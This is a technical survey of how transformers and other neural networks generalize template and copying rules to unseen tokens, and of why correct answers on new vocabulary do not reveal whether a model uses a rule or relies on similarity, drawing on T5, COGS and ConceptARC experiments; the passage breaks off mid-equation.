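A template is a string with placeholders, written as Greek letters. Replacing the placeholders with tokens gives an example. Each placeholder gets the same token wherever it occurs, and different placeholders get different tokens. The simplest task has two templates:

- αα, with the label +1
- αβ, with the label −1

The training data might contain AA and BB with the label +1, and AB and BA with the label −1. The test uses only tokens absent from training, so the model has to output +1 for CC and −1 for CD. The infants' patterns ABA and ABB are also templates, αβα and αββ.

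Templates can also contain ordinary tokens. For example, "α=1; β=−1; print(α)" has the label +1, and the same program ending in "print(β)" has the label −1. To predict the label correctly with new variable names, a model has to match the name in the print command with one of the two names before it.

### The table of dot products

Suppose the vocabulary consists of A, B, C and D in a one-hot code. The strings AAB and CCD then have these vectors:

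- AAB: (1, 0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0)
- CCD: (0, 0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0, 1)

The two strings have no vector in common. But if we take the dot product of every position with every position of the same string, we get

| AAB | A | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 |

for the first string and

| CCD | C | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
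| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 |

for the second. The numbers are identical. If X is the matrix with a string's vectors as its rows, this table is the product XXᵀ. It shows which positions hold the same token, but not which token that is. ABA has a different table, with the rows (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). A network that bases its answer only on the table follows an abstract rule, because the answer can't depend on particular tokens.

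A transformer does not receive this table as an input. Each layer runs several copies of attention in parallel, called heads, and a head scores a pair of tokens with embeddings x and y as

score = x · (W y),

where the matrix W combines two sets of trained weights. Even if W is random, the scores contain information about the table. When the first two tokens of a string are the same, a head gives them the same score, apart from any effect of their positions. When they differ, their scores usually differ as well. With many heads, the network can tell the two cases apart without having seen either token before.

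### What the theorem guarantees

Let f(x) be the trained network's answer to a string x, and let y be the correct label. The theorem states that

|f(x) − y| ≤ C √(log(1/δ) / n) + C √(1/ρ)

with probability at least 1 − δ − e^(−cn). Here n is the number of training examples, and δ is a small probability of failure that we can choose. The constants C and c depend on the templates, the labels and the network's settings. The bound covers every string that fits one of the templates, including strings made entirely of unseen symbols.

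The data diversity ρ measures how evenly the training examples use the vocabulary:

ρ = 1 / (highest probability that a given token replaces a placeholder).

For αα and αβ with 1,000 equally likely tokens, the highest probability is 2/1,000, because αβ uses two tokens. That makes ρ = 500 and √(1/ρ) about 0.04. With ten tokens, ρ is 5 and √(1/ρ) is about 0.45. More examples made from the same ten tokens would not reduce this second term, and halving it would take four times as many tokens. The theorem gives no value for C, so we can't use it to calculate how many tokens are enough.

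The proof applies to a transformer with one layer and infinite width, in which only the final readout is trained and all other weights keep their random starting values. Training minimizes squared error with a penalty on large weights, and no string may fit two templates. These conditions are far from ordinary training, but Boix-Adserà and colleagues also trained only the last layer of a finite transformer on αβα and αββ. This transformer generalized to new tokens, though it needed more examples and more passes through the data than one with all its weights trained.

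Because only the readout learns, a new string's score is again a weighted sum of its similarities K to the training strings, where K is now the dot product of two strings' fixed hidden vectors. CC has the same table as AA but a different one from AB, so K(CC, AA) differs from K(CC, AB). CC's similarities to the training strings are therefore nearly the same as those of any other doubled pair, and the network gives it nearly the same score.

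The answer spreads from AA to CC through similar hidden vectors, which makes the process look associative. The vectors are similar because each string repeats its token. The similarity can't come from the one-hot embeddings of A and C, which are perpendicular. High diversity matters because two training strings then seldom share a token, so the network gains little from learning about individual tokens.

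In the main experiments, the researchers trained all the weights of small transformers from scratch. They drew n examples from a vocabulary of n tokens, so on average each token replaced a placeholder only about twice. The test tokens had random embeddings, without any pretraining. Performance on them improved as n grew, but even simple tasks needed a large n.

### Fully connected networks

The same paper proves that fully connected networks fail on these tasks when given one-hot codes and trained from random, normally distributed weights. The proof is a version of the invariance argument about YY and YZ. The network's output, averaged over training runs, is the same for every string of unseen symbols. If the correct labels are +1 and −1, the expected squared error is therefore at least 1 for one of the two templates, which is no better than always outputting 0. This holds for any amount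 of training with gradient descent or Adam, although weights that solve the task do exist.

The proof depends on the one-hot code. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, gave fully connected networks a fixed random vector for each symbol, so that new symbols overlapped slightly with those from training. They first constructed a solution with only four hidden units. If s is the sum of the components of the first vector and t that of the second, the network calculates

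|s + t| − m |s − t|

and answers "same" if the result is positive. For two equal vectors, s = t and the result is 2|s|. For two different random vectors, the result is negative with probability (2/π) arctan m, which is about 94 per cent for m = 10.

Networks whose hidden layers changed substantially during training learned weights of this kind. These networks needed few training symbols, almost regardless of the number of dimensions. Networks whose hidden layers barely changed could also learn the task, but the number of symbols they needed grew with the number of dimensions, at worst with its square.

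### Copying an unseen symbol

Boix-Adserà and colleagues also studied a task where the answer is a token instead of +1 or −1. The template α has the label α, so the transformer must repeat its input. The standard design fails when the correct token was never an answer in training.

To see why, take a network with one attention layer and the same table for input embeddings and output vectors. With only one token in the text, attention has nothing to choose between, so the score for answering x with y is y · (M x). M is the matrix that determines what a head passes on from the token it attends to. If the network trains on repeating a token with embedding a, and its score is too low by an error d, one step on M changes the score for answering x with y by

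r × d × (a · y) × (a · x).

This calculation leaves out the push away from wrong answers and assumes that all embeddings have a length of 1. The score for answering a with a rises by r × d. For a new token with embedding k, the score of the correct answer k rises by only r × d × (a · k)². For random embeddings, (a · k)² averages 1/128 with 128 numbers and 1/512 with 512. By the theorem, as embeddings gain more numbers, the error on unseen symbols stops falling at the start of training. In experiments, transformers with larger embeddings also did worse at copying.

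Similar embeddings would not solve the problem, because similarity between inputs favours the practised answer over the correct one. If a · k is 0.3 and the input is k, the score of the correct answer, k, rises by 0.09 × r × d, but the score of the practised answer, a, rises by 0.3 × r × d. T5 did not make the mistake of giving practised answers for the letters k to t, perhaps because of its pretraining.

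The researchers propose two small changes, each of which adds one trainable number per head:

- In the comparison, W becomes W + aI, where I is the identity matrix and a is now a number. This adds a (x · y) to each score, so the head can use the table of dot products directly.
- In the output, M becomes M + bI. This adds b times the attended token's own embedding to what the head passes on.

With the second change, the score for answering k with k includes b (k · k). Training on any letter raises b, which raises the score for repeating every other letter by the same amount. The score for any wrong answer y increases in proportion to k · y, which is smaller than k · k. Because b isn't specific to any token, it can implement "repeat whatever you are given" for unseen symbols.

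On several template tasks, the modified transformers needed about a tenth of the data. The changes also helped GPT-2 when it was trained from scratch on Wikipedia articles. They added only 288 parameters to its 117 million and lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 64.00 to 60.46 on a small collection of articles and from 16.83 to 16.40 on a larger one. Ordinary pretraining may have a similar effect, since some heads of the pretrained GPT-2 have matrices with a strong diagonal, much like an added aI or bI. A later design, *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), gives the model a dedicated copying head. A version with 1.7 billion parameters copied random sequences better than ordinary models.

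The theorem about copying concerns the start of training from random weights, so it sets no limit on pretrained models. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) reports that frontier models copy random strings accurately but have trouble with repetitive ones. Asked to copy 300 identical characters, Qwen3.5 sometimes wrote too many, stopped too early or returned nothing. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) found that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro also failed on a substantial fraction of strings with repeated parts. This is probably because these models find their place by looking for a similar stretch of earlier text. If all the tokens are identical, every entry in the table of dot products is 1, so comparing tokens doesn't reveal how much has been copied.

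### When different tokens look equal

In these solutions, the network recognizes that two tokens are the same by how similar their vectors are. This is reliable with one-hot codes, because the dot product is 1 for equal tokens and 0 for different ones. With learned embeddings, different tokens can have similarities in between. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) reports a cosine similarity of 0.84 between the input embeddings of "National" with and without a leading space in a one-billion-parameter model.

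We can work out what a simple comparison would do with this pair. Suppose a network has learned to judge sameness from pairs of tokens with a cosine of either 1 or 0, and its score is

score = 2 × cosine − 1.

Equal tokens score +1, and tokens with perpendicular embeddings score −1. The two forms of "National" have a cosine of 0.84, so they score 2 × 0.84 − 1 = 0.68, and the network would classify them as the same. It would make this mistake with every pair of different tokens whose cosine is above 0.5. If training included such pairs labeled "different", the network could learn 12.5 × cosine − 11.5 instead, which gives +1 for a cosine of 1 and −1 for 0.84. But this requires a weight about six times as large and magnifies any small irregularities in the embeddings.

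Attention adds a further twist, because it makes tokens compete. Suppose a head's scores are 10 times the cosine, and the current token is "National" without the space. Among 100 earlier tokens, one is the version with the space and the other 99 are perpendicular to the current token. Attention weights are proportional to e raised to the score, so the near match receives

e^8.4 / (e^8.4 + 99) ≈ 98 per cent

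of the attention. If we replace one of the 99 with an exact copy of the current token, the copy gets 83 per cent and the near match 17. Such a head would mostly choose the right token when there is one, and a similar token when there isn't.

These figures are predictions from assumed weights, not measurements. The weakness is not specific to attention. In the solution with four hidden units, two different vectors with sums 1 and 0.9 give 1.9 − 10 × 0.1 = 0.9, so the network classifies them as the same. Whether this matters depends on the task. A model should usually ignore a leading space when it looks up an earlier mention of a word, but not when it has to copy a password.

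### Matching in trained language models

Access to the table does not ensure that a model uses it. In *Is the Computation of Abstract Sameness Relations Human-Like in Neural Language Models?*, Thoma and Roth (2022) gave BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet 16 groups of three tokens with one pattern, such as "river hue river" (ABA), then measured the probability the models assigned to new groups. All the tokens had pretrained embeddings. Whichever pattern came first, all three models assigned the highest probability to ABB, where the last two tokens match. These models are old, and *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that early heads in larger models do pass on the pattern of sameness instead of the tokens' identities.

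Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, are the clearest case of matching without learned identities. After "a b c a b", an induction head attends to the c that followed the first b and makes c more probable as the next token. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 127 million parameters on English text, then replaced everything specific to its vocabulary (the tokenizer, embeddings and output vectors) and trained it on new text. The model still used induction heads in the same places.

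Fittschen and colleagues also built these heads by hand in an otherwise random network. They removed the component that all tokens share from the comparison, so that only identity counted. Before training, the hand-built heads put 74 to 81 per cent of their attention on the correct token in repeated random sequences, where chance would give less than 1 per cent. After training on 30 million words, the network predicted text as well as one that had started with all the earlier model's layers. The experiment shows that a transformer can match unfamiliar tokens, but random embeddings are nearly perpendicular, so it did not test the heads on similar embeddings.

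Similarity seems to play a part when the embeddings are learned. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes induction heads as attending to whichever earlier token is most similar to the current one. Şahin and colleagues came closer to testing this by training models from scratch with an objective that left out every token that completed a pair of tokens already seen in the same text. This removed much of the training signal for copying, and accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66 per cent lower than in an ordinary model.

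The model could still learn to copy from near repetitions, such as a phrase with "National" in its other form. The researchers therefore trained another model and also left out tokens that completed a similar pair, with a cosine similarity above 0.3 for both members. Its accuracy was 89 per cent lower than the ordinary model's, so near repetitions had probably helped the first model learn to copy exact ones. But the stricter criterion excluded 52.5 per cent of all tokens instead of 31.7, and some of the further drop in accuracy may come from having less to learn from. Leaving out randomly chosen tokens made almost no difference in a control run, but that run matched only the 31.7 per cent.

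Exact and approximate copying also seem to depend partly on different heads. When *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) disabled the heads that copy individual tokens, several models began to paraphrase a text instead of repeating it, so the remaining heads still carried much of its meaning.

A complete model can avoid errors that a single comparison would make. In *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026), a language model had to decide whether two names referred to the same person. When both names were in Devanagari script, it rejected every wrong match, even when the wrong name was as close in spelling to the first name as the right one was. The test measured similarity of spelling, not of embeddings, so it is only indirect evidence against the prediction.

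False matches should be most common among undertrained tokens, since their embeddings can be unusually similar, as with the unused tokens of Gemma 3. A head that compares such tokens by their dot products would treat many of them as nearly identical. *MUTANT* (2025) uses this similarity between embeddings to find undertrained tokens in other models. It averages the embeddings of dummy tokens that never occurred in training and lists the vocabulary entries nearest to the average.

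## Why correct answers on new vocabulary do not reveal the mechanism

A transformer can use attention to follow a general rule for repeating tokens. After training on the letters a to j, T5 also repeated k to t. It may have learned such a rule, or it may have relied on the embeddings that single letters acquired in pretraining. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues argue that the model's answers alone cannot show which it did. Their criticism applies to all end-to-end evaluation, which judges a model only by its inputs and outputs.

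### The missing premise

Studies that credit a model with a rule often argue like this:

1. A certain rule describes the task.
2. The model succeeds at the task.
3. Therefore, the model has learned the rule.

Correct answers on new vocabulary don't show that a model has learned the rule, because a system can behave as a rule describes without having learned it. A thrown ball, for example, follows a parabola without using a formula. The inference is valid only if we also assume that the model would fail at the task if it had not learned the rule.

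Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues found that earlier work took this premise for granted. They quote a 2021 paper that credits BERT with syntactic, semantic, commonsense and logical "knowledge". The word can mean knowing how to do something or knowing that something is true, a distinction they take from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Doing well on logic problems shows that a model knows how to solve them, but does not show that it has learned the rules of logic.

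To support the premise, researchers would need a baseline score from a model that answers only by association but is otherwise as capable as the one they are testing. Unlike a baseline for guessing, this one is not easy to calculate, because "associative" describes a way of answering and not a particular model. Suppose a classifier that compares strings by the cosine similarity of T5's input embeddings fails to detect repeated letters. This rules out only that method of association, and T5 might instead rely on similar hidden states or compare embeddings component by component. Researchers also cannot remove the rule from T5 and test what remains, because nobody knows where the rule would be or whether there is one.

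Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues therefore describe the "unfalsifiability of non-symbolic explanations". Wrong answers don't show that a model lacks the rule either, because a model that has it can still fail for another reason, such as a neglected embedding. The researchers see no simple fix, but recommend giving a model several similar tasks under slightly different conditions to see where its performance changes.

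### Two sets of ten letters

They did this with four tasks:

- *Copying and reversal*: repeat a string or write it backwards, depending on whether the input begins with "copy" or "reverse".
- *Copy/reverse detection*: decide whether the second of two strings is a copy of the first or its reversal.
- *Palindrome detection*: decide whether a string reads the same in both directions.
- *Repetition detection*: decide whether any letter occurs more than once.

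Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues used a version of T5 with 220 million parameters. In the first task it writes a string, and in the other three it chooses between two labels. For each task, they fine-tuned it on 8,000 examples with strings of up to ten letters, used another 2,000 to choose the best stage of training, and tested it on 10,000.

In the held-out condition, all the training strings used the letters a to j and all the test strings used k to t. In the vocabulary flip, each class had its own letters during training, and the classes swapped letters in the test. For repetition detection, T5 might train on "a b a" as an example with a repetition and "k l m" as one without, and then have to classify "k l k" and "a b c". The experiments also varied the probability that a training example uses the other class's letters, called the mixing ratio. The table gives the percentage of correct answers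 on the test.

| Class | Held-out letters | Flip, no mixing | Flip, 1% mixing | Flip, 10% mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 100 | 75 | 100 | 100 |
| Reversal | 97 | 72 | 99 | 99 |
| Detection: copy | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Detection: reversal | 88 | 0 | 94 | 100 |
| Palindrome | 100 | 7 | 9 | 90 |
| No palindrome | 90 | 0 | 2 | 91 |
| Repetition | 96 | 8 | 27 | 30 |
| No repetition | 100 | 10 | 12 | 10 |

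### What each condition rules out

Testing on held-out letters rules out the possibility that T5 memorized an answer for each string or letter in the fine-tuning data, but it doesn't rule out the associative chain. All twenty letters had embeddings from pretraining, so an answer that T5 learned for one region of the embedding space during fine-tuning could carry over to the held-out letters, k to t. Tokens without pretrained embeddings would make a harder test. We would expect scores of 88 to 100 per cent from a rule, but also from an association that works well.

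With the flip, a model that relies on letter associations will get "k l k" wrong, because training has linked the letters k to t with "no repetition". Success would therefore be impressive. But the flip also creates a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in training without being part of the task. Without mixing, the letters predict the class perfectly, so the training data does not favour the intended rule over the shortcut.

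T5 took the shortcut, consistently giving the answer that went with the letters in the test strings. It scored 0 to 10 per cent on the three detection tasks, where guessing would have given about 50. This doesn't show that it was unable to learn the rule. When both classes used the letters a to j, so that the letters were no help, the same model learned to detect repetitions and correctly classified 96 to 100 per cent of strings with new letters.

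The update formula for a linear readout suggests why the shortcut persists. Each training step is proportional to the error d, so once the letters alone give the right answer for every training example, the errors are close to zero and little pushes the network towards another solution. Mixing restores some of this pressure because every exception produces a large error. A ratio of 1 per cent, or about 80 exceptions among the 8,000 training examples, was enough for copy/reverse detection, while palindrome detection needed about 800 exceptions.

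Repetition detection stayed at 30 per cent or below even with 800 exceptions, which Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues take as a sign of an obstacle to learning abstract rules. The training scores point to a narrower explanation. If T5 gets every ordinary training example right and a share x of the exceptions, then with 10 per cent mixing

training accuracy = 0.90 + 0.10 × x.

The test consists entirely of strings like the exceptions, so we can use the test scores for x. This predicts a training accuracy of 93 per cent for strings with a repetition and 91 per cent for those without, exactly the figures the researchers report. T5 had evidently not learned most of the exceptions it was trained on. The low test scores therefore don't come from T5 learning a rule on some letters and failing to apply it to others.

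It is less clear why repetition detection needs more exceptions. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues suggest that the other two detection tasks are easier because they compare letters in fixed positions, such as the first and last, whereas a repetition can occur anywhere.

The small vocabulary also strengthens the shortcut. In *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter*, Guan and Bradic (2026) analysed a simplified transformer that classifies strings of new symbols. They proved that it learns the sum of an ideal classifier, which depends only on the pattern, and a disturbance from tokens that training strings happen to share. Strings overlap more often when the vocabulary is small, but whether this causes errors depends on how the overlaps are arranged. In a flip without mixing, strings made from ten letters overlap constantly, and any two that share a letter also share a label, so the disturbances should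 reinforce each other instead of partly cancelling out.

### Input and output as external memory

Copying and reversal are the exceptions in the table. Even without mixing, T5 got 72 to 75 per cent of these tasks right under the flip. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues propose that this is because T5 can use its input and output as a memory outside the network.

The proposal draws on a classical idea of what makes a system symbolic. In a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer, a processor called the head reads and writes symbols on a tape, which serves as the memory. Because the processor and memory are separate, an instruction can refer to a place in memory without specifying what is stored there, so the machine can easily apply one operation to many inputs. Critics such as the cognitive scientists Randy Gallistel and Adam King have argued that neural networks cannot do this, because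 every part of a network affects the information held by the others, so no part can serve as a separate memory.

On the new proposal, a transformer does not need a separate memory inside the network. To copy a string, it repeats two operations:

1. It attends to the next position in the input, whatever letter is there. For reversal, it goes backwards from the end.
2. It writes that letter to the output, which it can read at later steps to keep track of its progress.

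Location-based addressing means choosing a position without regard to its contents. The transformer is then the processor in a larger system that is symbolic as a whole. In the detection tasks, T5 has to answer after encoding the input once, so it would have to make all its comparisons internally. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues think this is why T5 did worse on those tasks.

However, copying and reversal differ from the detection tasks in more than their use of memory. In copying and reversal, the prefix specifies the operation, and it remains correct when the two tasks swap letters. In the detection tasks, only the pattern indicates the right class. T5 may have done better at copying simply because it could follow the prefix. During training for the flip, it had also been trained to output all twenty letters, a to j in one task and k to t in the other.

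A single encoding of the input is also less restrictive than the proposal suggests. *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2023) proves that one attention unit, with ordinary networks processing each item before and after it, can solve a related problem: determining, for each number in a list, whether it and another number in the list add up to a multiple of some fixed number. Detecting a repetition also requires comparing only pairs. For groups of three, a single layer would have to grow considerably with the length of the list. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. T5's training evidently did find some that work, since the model detected repetitions among held-out letters almost perfectly.

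Transformers do not generally seem to copy by location. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) reports that transformers trained to copy strings of distinct tokens could copy longer strings than those in training, but transformers trained on strings with repeated tokens could not do so reliably. If they copied by location, repeated tokens would make no difference, because each occurrence has its own position.

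Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*, found traces of the same weakness in pretrained Llama and Qwen models. They had the models copy paragraphs of meaningless Latin-like text, each about 500 tokens long. Nearly all the errors began at a token that appeared more than once in the paragraph with different tokens after it, where an induction head could copy the wrong continuation. Disabling the induction heads also ruined the models' ability to copy distinct tokens.

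These results count against location-based addressing as a general account of copying, but they don't show how T5 copied strings of at most ten letters. The Llama and Qwen models were also almost perfect on strings of up to 50 tokens, with or without repetitions. Searching by content is also compatible with an external memory, since a system can look up a stored item by its contents.

Even if the proposal is right, it does not imply that T5 has an abstract rule for copying. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues assume that the model learns separately how to reproduce each letter. T5 would then choose a position independently of the letters, but writing a letter would still depend on what it had learned about that particular letter.

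A more direct test would let T5 write down its comparisons before answering yes or no. If the problem is a lack of external memory, this should improve its answers under the flip. But written steps can also create new shortcuts, as Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*. They compared a model that reads all its earlier steps with one that solves each subproblem in a separate text and passes on only the answer. Given enough training data, both did well on problems like those in training. When the sequence of steps was modestly longer, accuracy collapsed for the model that read all its steps, while the other stayed accurate. In some training data, an intermediate result always equaled the final answer, and the model that could see this result learned to copy it. External memory therefore protects against shortcuts only if the model reads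 just the relevant part.

### Separating rules from similarity

The T5 experiments closely match two of the conditions that Dasgupta and colleagues adapted from psychology. Held-out letters are like the first "dax" and "fep" test, where a rule and overall similarity predict the same answer. The flip without mixing matches a condition they call cue conflict, in which the learner sees a green diamond called "dax" and a purple circle called "fep", then has to name a green circle. Colour and shape predicted the label equally well in training, so the answer shows which of the two the learner relies on.

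The answer "fep" doesn't show whether the learner follows a rule, because a learner with the rule "circles are feps" and one that mainly notices resemblance in shape would both give it. Similarly, T5 could have failed the flip by following the rule "the letters a to j mean yes". That rule is not abstract, because it names particular inputs, but it is still a rule. Failure under the flip is therefore weak evidence that T5 lacks abstract rules, and weak evidence that it relies on similarity.

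Partial exposure does separate the two. It adds a purple diamond, also a "fep", to the cue-conflict examples. For repetition detection, the model would train on strings with and without repetitions in the letters a to j, but only on strings without repetitions in k to t. The test would use strings with repetitions in k to t. The intended rule would still fit the training data, but the letters alone would not. A drop well below the 96 per cent accuracy that T5 reached with held-out letters would measure how strongly the letters influence its answer. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues did not run this version.

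Dasgupta and colleagues did run it on film reviews, with a small recurrent network that classified them as positive or negative. The word "film" is about equally common in both kinds of review, so it should not matter. The test reviews all contained the word and had the same sentiment, say positive. The researchers varied only which training reviews contained it:

- None did (zero-shot): 84 per cent of the test reviews classified correctly.
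- Half of the negative ones and none of the positive ones did (partial exposure): 30.1 per cent.
- All of the negative ones and none of the positive ones did (cue conflict): 19.7 per cent.

The network had learned to recognize sentiment well enough to handle a new word. After it had seen the word only in negative reviews, it misclassified most positive reviews that contained it, even though sentiment alone could still classify every training example. An ordinary test with new words would have shown only the 84 per cent and missed these errors.

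The same effect occurred with photographs of faces. A network was trained to recognize men without seeing any blond men. It classified 60 per cent of blond men correctly when its training data included blond women, and 75 per cent when the researchers removed those pictures. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that the effect is not just sensitivity to a correlation between features, because the drop largely disappeared with another training set in which the correlation was equally strong. However, that set also included some examples of the combination being tested, which may be why the networks did better.

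Transformers can generalize by a rule or by overall similarity. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, gave small transformers a partial exposure test using artificial stimuli with two equally learnable features. When the models learned the labels through training, they relied entirely on the feature that determined the label. When the labelled examples were in the input instead, the models used overall similarity and were equally likely to choose either label. A similar model did follow the rule from examples in its input after training on sequences that required it to do so.

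Chan and colleagues also tested pretrained language models, using invented labels and words for shapes and colours. A model with one billion parameters relied almost entirely on similarity, while one with 70 billion was partly rule-based. A result for one model, or for one way of presenting the examples, is therefore weak evidence about transformers in general. Even a model that is rule-based in this sense need not have learned an abstract rule.

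### The same score from different rules

The missing premise would matter less if models with the same accuracy usually learned the same rule. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested this with 270 small transformers that classified strings of parentheses. Two rules classified every training string correctly. One accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the other also requires proper nesting. All the models reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on new strings of the same kind.

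The researchers then tested the models on strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but are not nested. Some models accepted nearly all of these, so they were counting. Others rejected most of them, as the nesting rule requires. A third group used only the first symbol. These models must have used a better method on ordinary strings, because the first symbol gives the wrong answer for half of the strings that should be rejected. On the unfamiliar strings, they apparently reverted to a rule learned early in training.

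All the models in the third group had one layer and trained without weight decay, and no one-layer model learned nesting. Among larger models, the outcome also depended on the random starting weights, as *Patterning* (2026) also notes. Two networks with the same design, data and near-perfect score can therefore follow different rules.

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, looked for a similar gap in large models. They used the 480 puzzles in ConceptARC. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured cells before and after a transformation, and the solver has to apply the same transformation to a new grid. The models received the grids as text, with a number for each colour, and had to give both the rule and the answer. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, solved 75.6 per cent of the puzzles with access to Python,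 compared with 73 per cent for people who saw the grids as pictures.

About 27 per cent of o3's correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, compared with about 7 per cent of people's. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 instead produced the rule "take the least frequent numbers, sort them and choose the second smallest". This fitted all the examples and gave the right answer, but only because of the arbitrary numbers that stood for the colours.

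A model may state a rule other than the one it used. Beger and colleagues checked this and found that the answer matched the stated rule in over 90 per cent of the cases they examined, so the rules are useful evidence but do not prove how the model worked. The comparison with people is also uncertain, because the researchers could not classify about 19 per cent of the rules that accompanied people's correct answers.

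Accuracy can also understate a model's ability. When o3 received the puzzles as pictures, it solved only 29.2 per cent but stated the intended rule for 40.0 per cent. It often identified the transformation but failed to produce the correct grid.

A change of scale can have a similar effect. In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on puzzles of this type, using generators that produce many versions of the same transformation. Accuracy dropped sharply when they changed the grid size but kept the transformation the same. The models may have learned something specific to the grid sizes used in training. But larger grids also take more text to represent, so a model that has learned the transformation might still fail to track positions in the grid.

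Newer models can also give identical answers while stating different rules. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) describes a frontier model that was given the same request twice. It made the same decisions on a set of test items both times, but the two rules it stated would give different decisions on 450 other possible items. This is only one pair of requests, and the test items were poor at distinguishing between rules, which is also why the answers could agree.

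### How much a passed test is worth

Any finite set of observations is compatible with more than one explanation, a problem that philosophers call underdetermination, and scientists draw conclusions anyway. The ambiguity is therefore not special to this case, but correct answers alone still do not establish that a network uses a rule. We should ask how strongly a result favours one explanation over the other.

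Bayes' theorem gives the answer. The odds are the probability of one explanation divided by the probability of the other, and a test result changes them as follows:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the result with a rule / probability of the result with association).

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model can learn the abstract rule and a 50% chance that it can only associate. The pass rates in this table are invented to show how the calculation works and are not estimates for T5. All figures are percentages.

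| Test | Passes if it can learn the rule | Passes if it can only associate | Probability of the rule after a pass | Probability of the rule after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out letters | 95 | 90 | 51 | 33 |
| Partial exposure | 90 | 15 | 86 | 11 |
| Flip without mixing | 30 | 3 | 91 | 42 |

Passing the test with held-out letters raises the probability of the rule only from 50 to 51 per cent, because both kinds of model usually pass. The partial-exposure test is informative whether the model passes or fails. Passing the flip test would be strong evidence for the rule, but failing it lowers the probability only to 42 per cent, because a model that could learn the rule will often take the shortcut instead.

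Repeating a weak test doesn't help much. Ten passes with held-out vocabularies would raise the probability to only 63 per cent even if the tests were independent, and they would not be, because the same pretrained embeddings could help the model in all ten.

If a model would always fail without the rule, a purely associative model would never pass, and a single success would show that the model uses the rule. Success can still be strong evidence if an associative model would sometimes pass, but its strength depends on how often that would happen, so the baseline is still necessary.

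For simple data, researchers can estimate an associative model's pass rate under partial exposure by running the test on learners whose method they know. Dasgupta and colleagues did this with a linear classifier and a method that compares inputs with stored examples. The estimate is much less certain for a pretrained model such as T5, because its hidden states may contain similarities that no simple learner reproduces. If this pass rate could be anywhere from 15 to 60 per cent, a pass would raise the probability that the model uses the rule to between 60 and 86 per cent.

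## Testing pretrained models with tokens that have no learned embedding

T5's success with the letters k to t is hard to interpret because pretraining had already given each of them an embedding. The same problem arises with words. Researchers can withhold "hedgehog" from a task's training data, but if the word appeared in the pretraining text, the model already has an embedding that reflects how English uses it. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, compare this to a flawed version of the wug test. In the original test, from 1958, the psychologist Jean Berko showed children an invented creature called a wug and asked what two of them would be. She used an invented word so that children couldn't answer by remembering its plural, as they might if asked about a real word like "slug".

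### Replacing the hedgehog

Kim and colleagues worked with *COGS* (2020), a benchmark in which a model translates English sentences into logical formulas that state who did what. The training data contain a withheld word such as "hedgehog" in only one sentence, for instance as the subject of "The hedgehog ate the cake". The test uses it differently, as in "The girl saw the hedgehog". T5 had almost certainly met such sentences among its trillion tokens of pretraining text, so the researchers replaced the withheld words in two ways:

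- *Invented strings*, such as "bahufowu", which they confirmed did not occur in the pretraining text. T5's tokenizer cuts such a string into familiar pieces.
- *New tokens*, 21 in all, each with its own new embedding. The embeddings started as random numbers, as the average of all existing embeddings plus some noise, or as leftover rows of T5's table that pretraining had never used.

They then fine-tuned T5 until it handled the one training sentence for each word perfectly. To check whether the replacements were difficult in themselves, they also tested it on new sentences in which each word kept its use from training. The table shows the percentage of correct formulas.

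| Withheld words | Familiar use | New use |
|---|---|---|
| Real words | 97.3 | 96.3 |
| Invented strings | 70–78 | 74–80 |
| New tokens, random start | 79.3 | 36.8 |
| New tokens, average start | 37.9 | 7.0 |
| New tokens, leftover rows | 40.4 | 6.8 |

With invented strings, T5 did no worse on new uses than on familiar ones. The strings themselves lowered accuracy, perhaps because T5 had to reproduce several pieces in the right order. With random new tokens, accuracy fell by a further 42 points when the use changed. About 97 per cent of T5's answers for new uses contained at least one new token, so it could produce them, but most of the formulas were wrong.

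The other two starting points probably did worse because they made the new tokens hard to tell apart. Embeddings that all start near the average are close to one another, and Lazić and colleagues prove that unused rows can become so. If two tokens never occur as answers in training, a step of gradient descent changes the distance between their output vectors as follows:

new distance ≤ (1 − rλ + r h² p) × old distance

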